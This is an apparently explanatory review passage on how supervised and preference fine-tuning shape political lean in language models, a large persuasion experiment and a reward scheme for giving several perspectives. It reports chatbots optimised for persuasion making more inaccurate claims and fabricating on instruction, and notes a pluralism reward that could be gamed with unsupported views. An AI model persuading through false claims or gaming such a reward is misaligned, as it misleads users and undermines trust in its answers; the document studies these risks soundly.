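Comparing base models with finished ones doesn't show which stage of fine-tuning caused a difference. According to Fulay and colleagues, Santurkar and colleagues found that base models leaned further right and that fine-tuning moved them left. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found smaller effects on most questions and reversed effects on a few, such as one about stay-at-home parenting. Either result could come from supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or both. Moore and colleagues' comparison of how consistent base and tuned models are has the same limit.

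Studies of finished models provide even less evidence about the cause. *PoliticsBench* (2026) placed seven of eight chatbots left of centre and found no significant lean in the eighth, Grok. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), judges classed 81% of GPT's answers as neutral, 13% as liberal and 6% as conservative. The companies' own neutrality tests also use finished models.

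| Study | What differs between the models compared | What the comparison can help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | Tuning stage, method and dataset, varied separately | Whether supervised or preference tuning sets a stance |
| Shapira and colleagues | A supervised model and its preference-tuned successor | Whether preference tuning adds sycophancy |
| Christian and colleagues | The original language model, with the same preference data | Whether pretraining affects a reward model |
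| *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* | Base model and finished model | What fine-tuning does as a whole |

Only the first two papers isolate preference tuning, and only the first deals with stances on disputed issues. Its results favour the rival account for the datasets it tested, though preference tuning did make the answers less neutral. It did not test pretraining.

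The effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning can also be hard to separate. The neutral answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already tuned on human preferences. A model that learns to imitate those answers in supervised fine-tuning may be picking up the effects of GPT-3.5's preference tuning.

### Rewarding persuasion

A developer could also train a chatbot to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects accuracy. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after. Another AI model then checked 466,769 of the chatbots' factual claims, and its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers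 on a sample of the claims.

The researchers compared two methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. One was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The other used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose the one to send.

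| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

Training for persuasion did not always make the models less accurate. The method that made them more persuasive also made them modestly less accurate, while the method that failed to make them more persuasive improved their accuracy. The reward model only selected replies and did not retrain the chatbot. Full preference tuning towards the same reward would push the chatbot in the same direction, but the experiment did not measure how far.

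Accuracy dropped more between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not said what changed in training, so the cause could be something other than preference tuning. Telling the newer version to rely on facts and evidence also reduced its share of accurate claims, from 78% to 62%.

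The most persuasive chatbots made more claims of every kind, and more of those claims were wrong. But the false claims do not seem to be why they persuaded people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. A reward for changing minds may lead to fabrication indirectly, by favouring answers with more details than the model can support. FLAME's developers found a similar problem with rewards for long answers. A preference for confident wording would make the false details harder to spot.

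### Rewarding several views

If labellers' preferences do not reliably favour balance, a developer can reward balance directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to give several perspectives without being asked. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable at a given time.

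They started from ValuePrism, a collection of everyday moral situations with perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. After removing duplicates and adding new perspectives, they had about 31,000 situations with at least five perspectives each. The models first learned from examples to list their perspectives and then summarise them in ordinary prose. In the reinforcement-learning stage, each model wrote a group of answers to the same prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The score was roughly:

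reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × distinctness + up to 0.2 for format

Coverage is the share of the reference perspectives that the answer matches, according to a model that compares sentences by meaning. Each perspective in the answer can match only one reference. Distinctness is the share of the answer's perspectives that do not repeat one another. When the researchers left out distinctness, answers kept getting longer as the chatbot was trained to raise its coverage. When they gave distinctness the same weight as coverage, the chatbot's score for matching the references fell from 55 to 44 on prompts with five reference perspectives.

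In the researchers' own test, a separate model scored how well each answer expressed the reference perspectives. The table shows the share of answers that passed the threshold and the scores from OP-Bench, an outside test of how well answers represent different opinions.

| Model | Share passing the researchers' test | OP-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 26% | 0.34 |
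| Qwen3-8B, after the new training | 78% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 52% | 0.44 |

The trained model beat GPT-5.4 by a wide margin on questions like those it had trained on but scored slightly lower on the outside test, so some of its advantage must have come from learning what the reference lists look like. The gain on the outside test is still considerable for a small model. It reflects both training stages, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of it.

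The main risk is that the reward does not depend on whether a view has any support. Suppose one answer gives all five reference perspectives and another gives the same five plus three that no evidence supports. Both have full coverage, and if no perspective repeats another, both have full distinctness. If their formatting is also the same, they earn the same reward, even though only five of the eight views in the second answer are defensible, a validity of 63%. GPT-5.4 did rate the study's answers for factuality, but Fu and colleagues combine that rating with ratings for clarity, depth, helpfulness and engagement.

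The training data could make the problem worse on factual questions. The researchers discarded situations with only one or two perspectives and added perspectives to those with three or four, so every prompt trained the model to include at least five. That may suit moral dilemmas, but a model that did the same when asked whether vaccines cause autism would have to add four wrong answers to the correct one. The researchers did not test their models on such questions.
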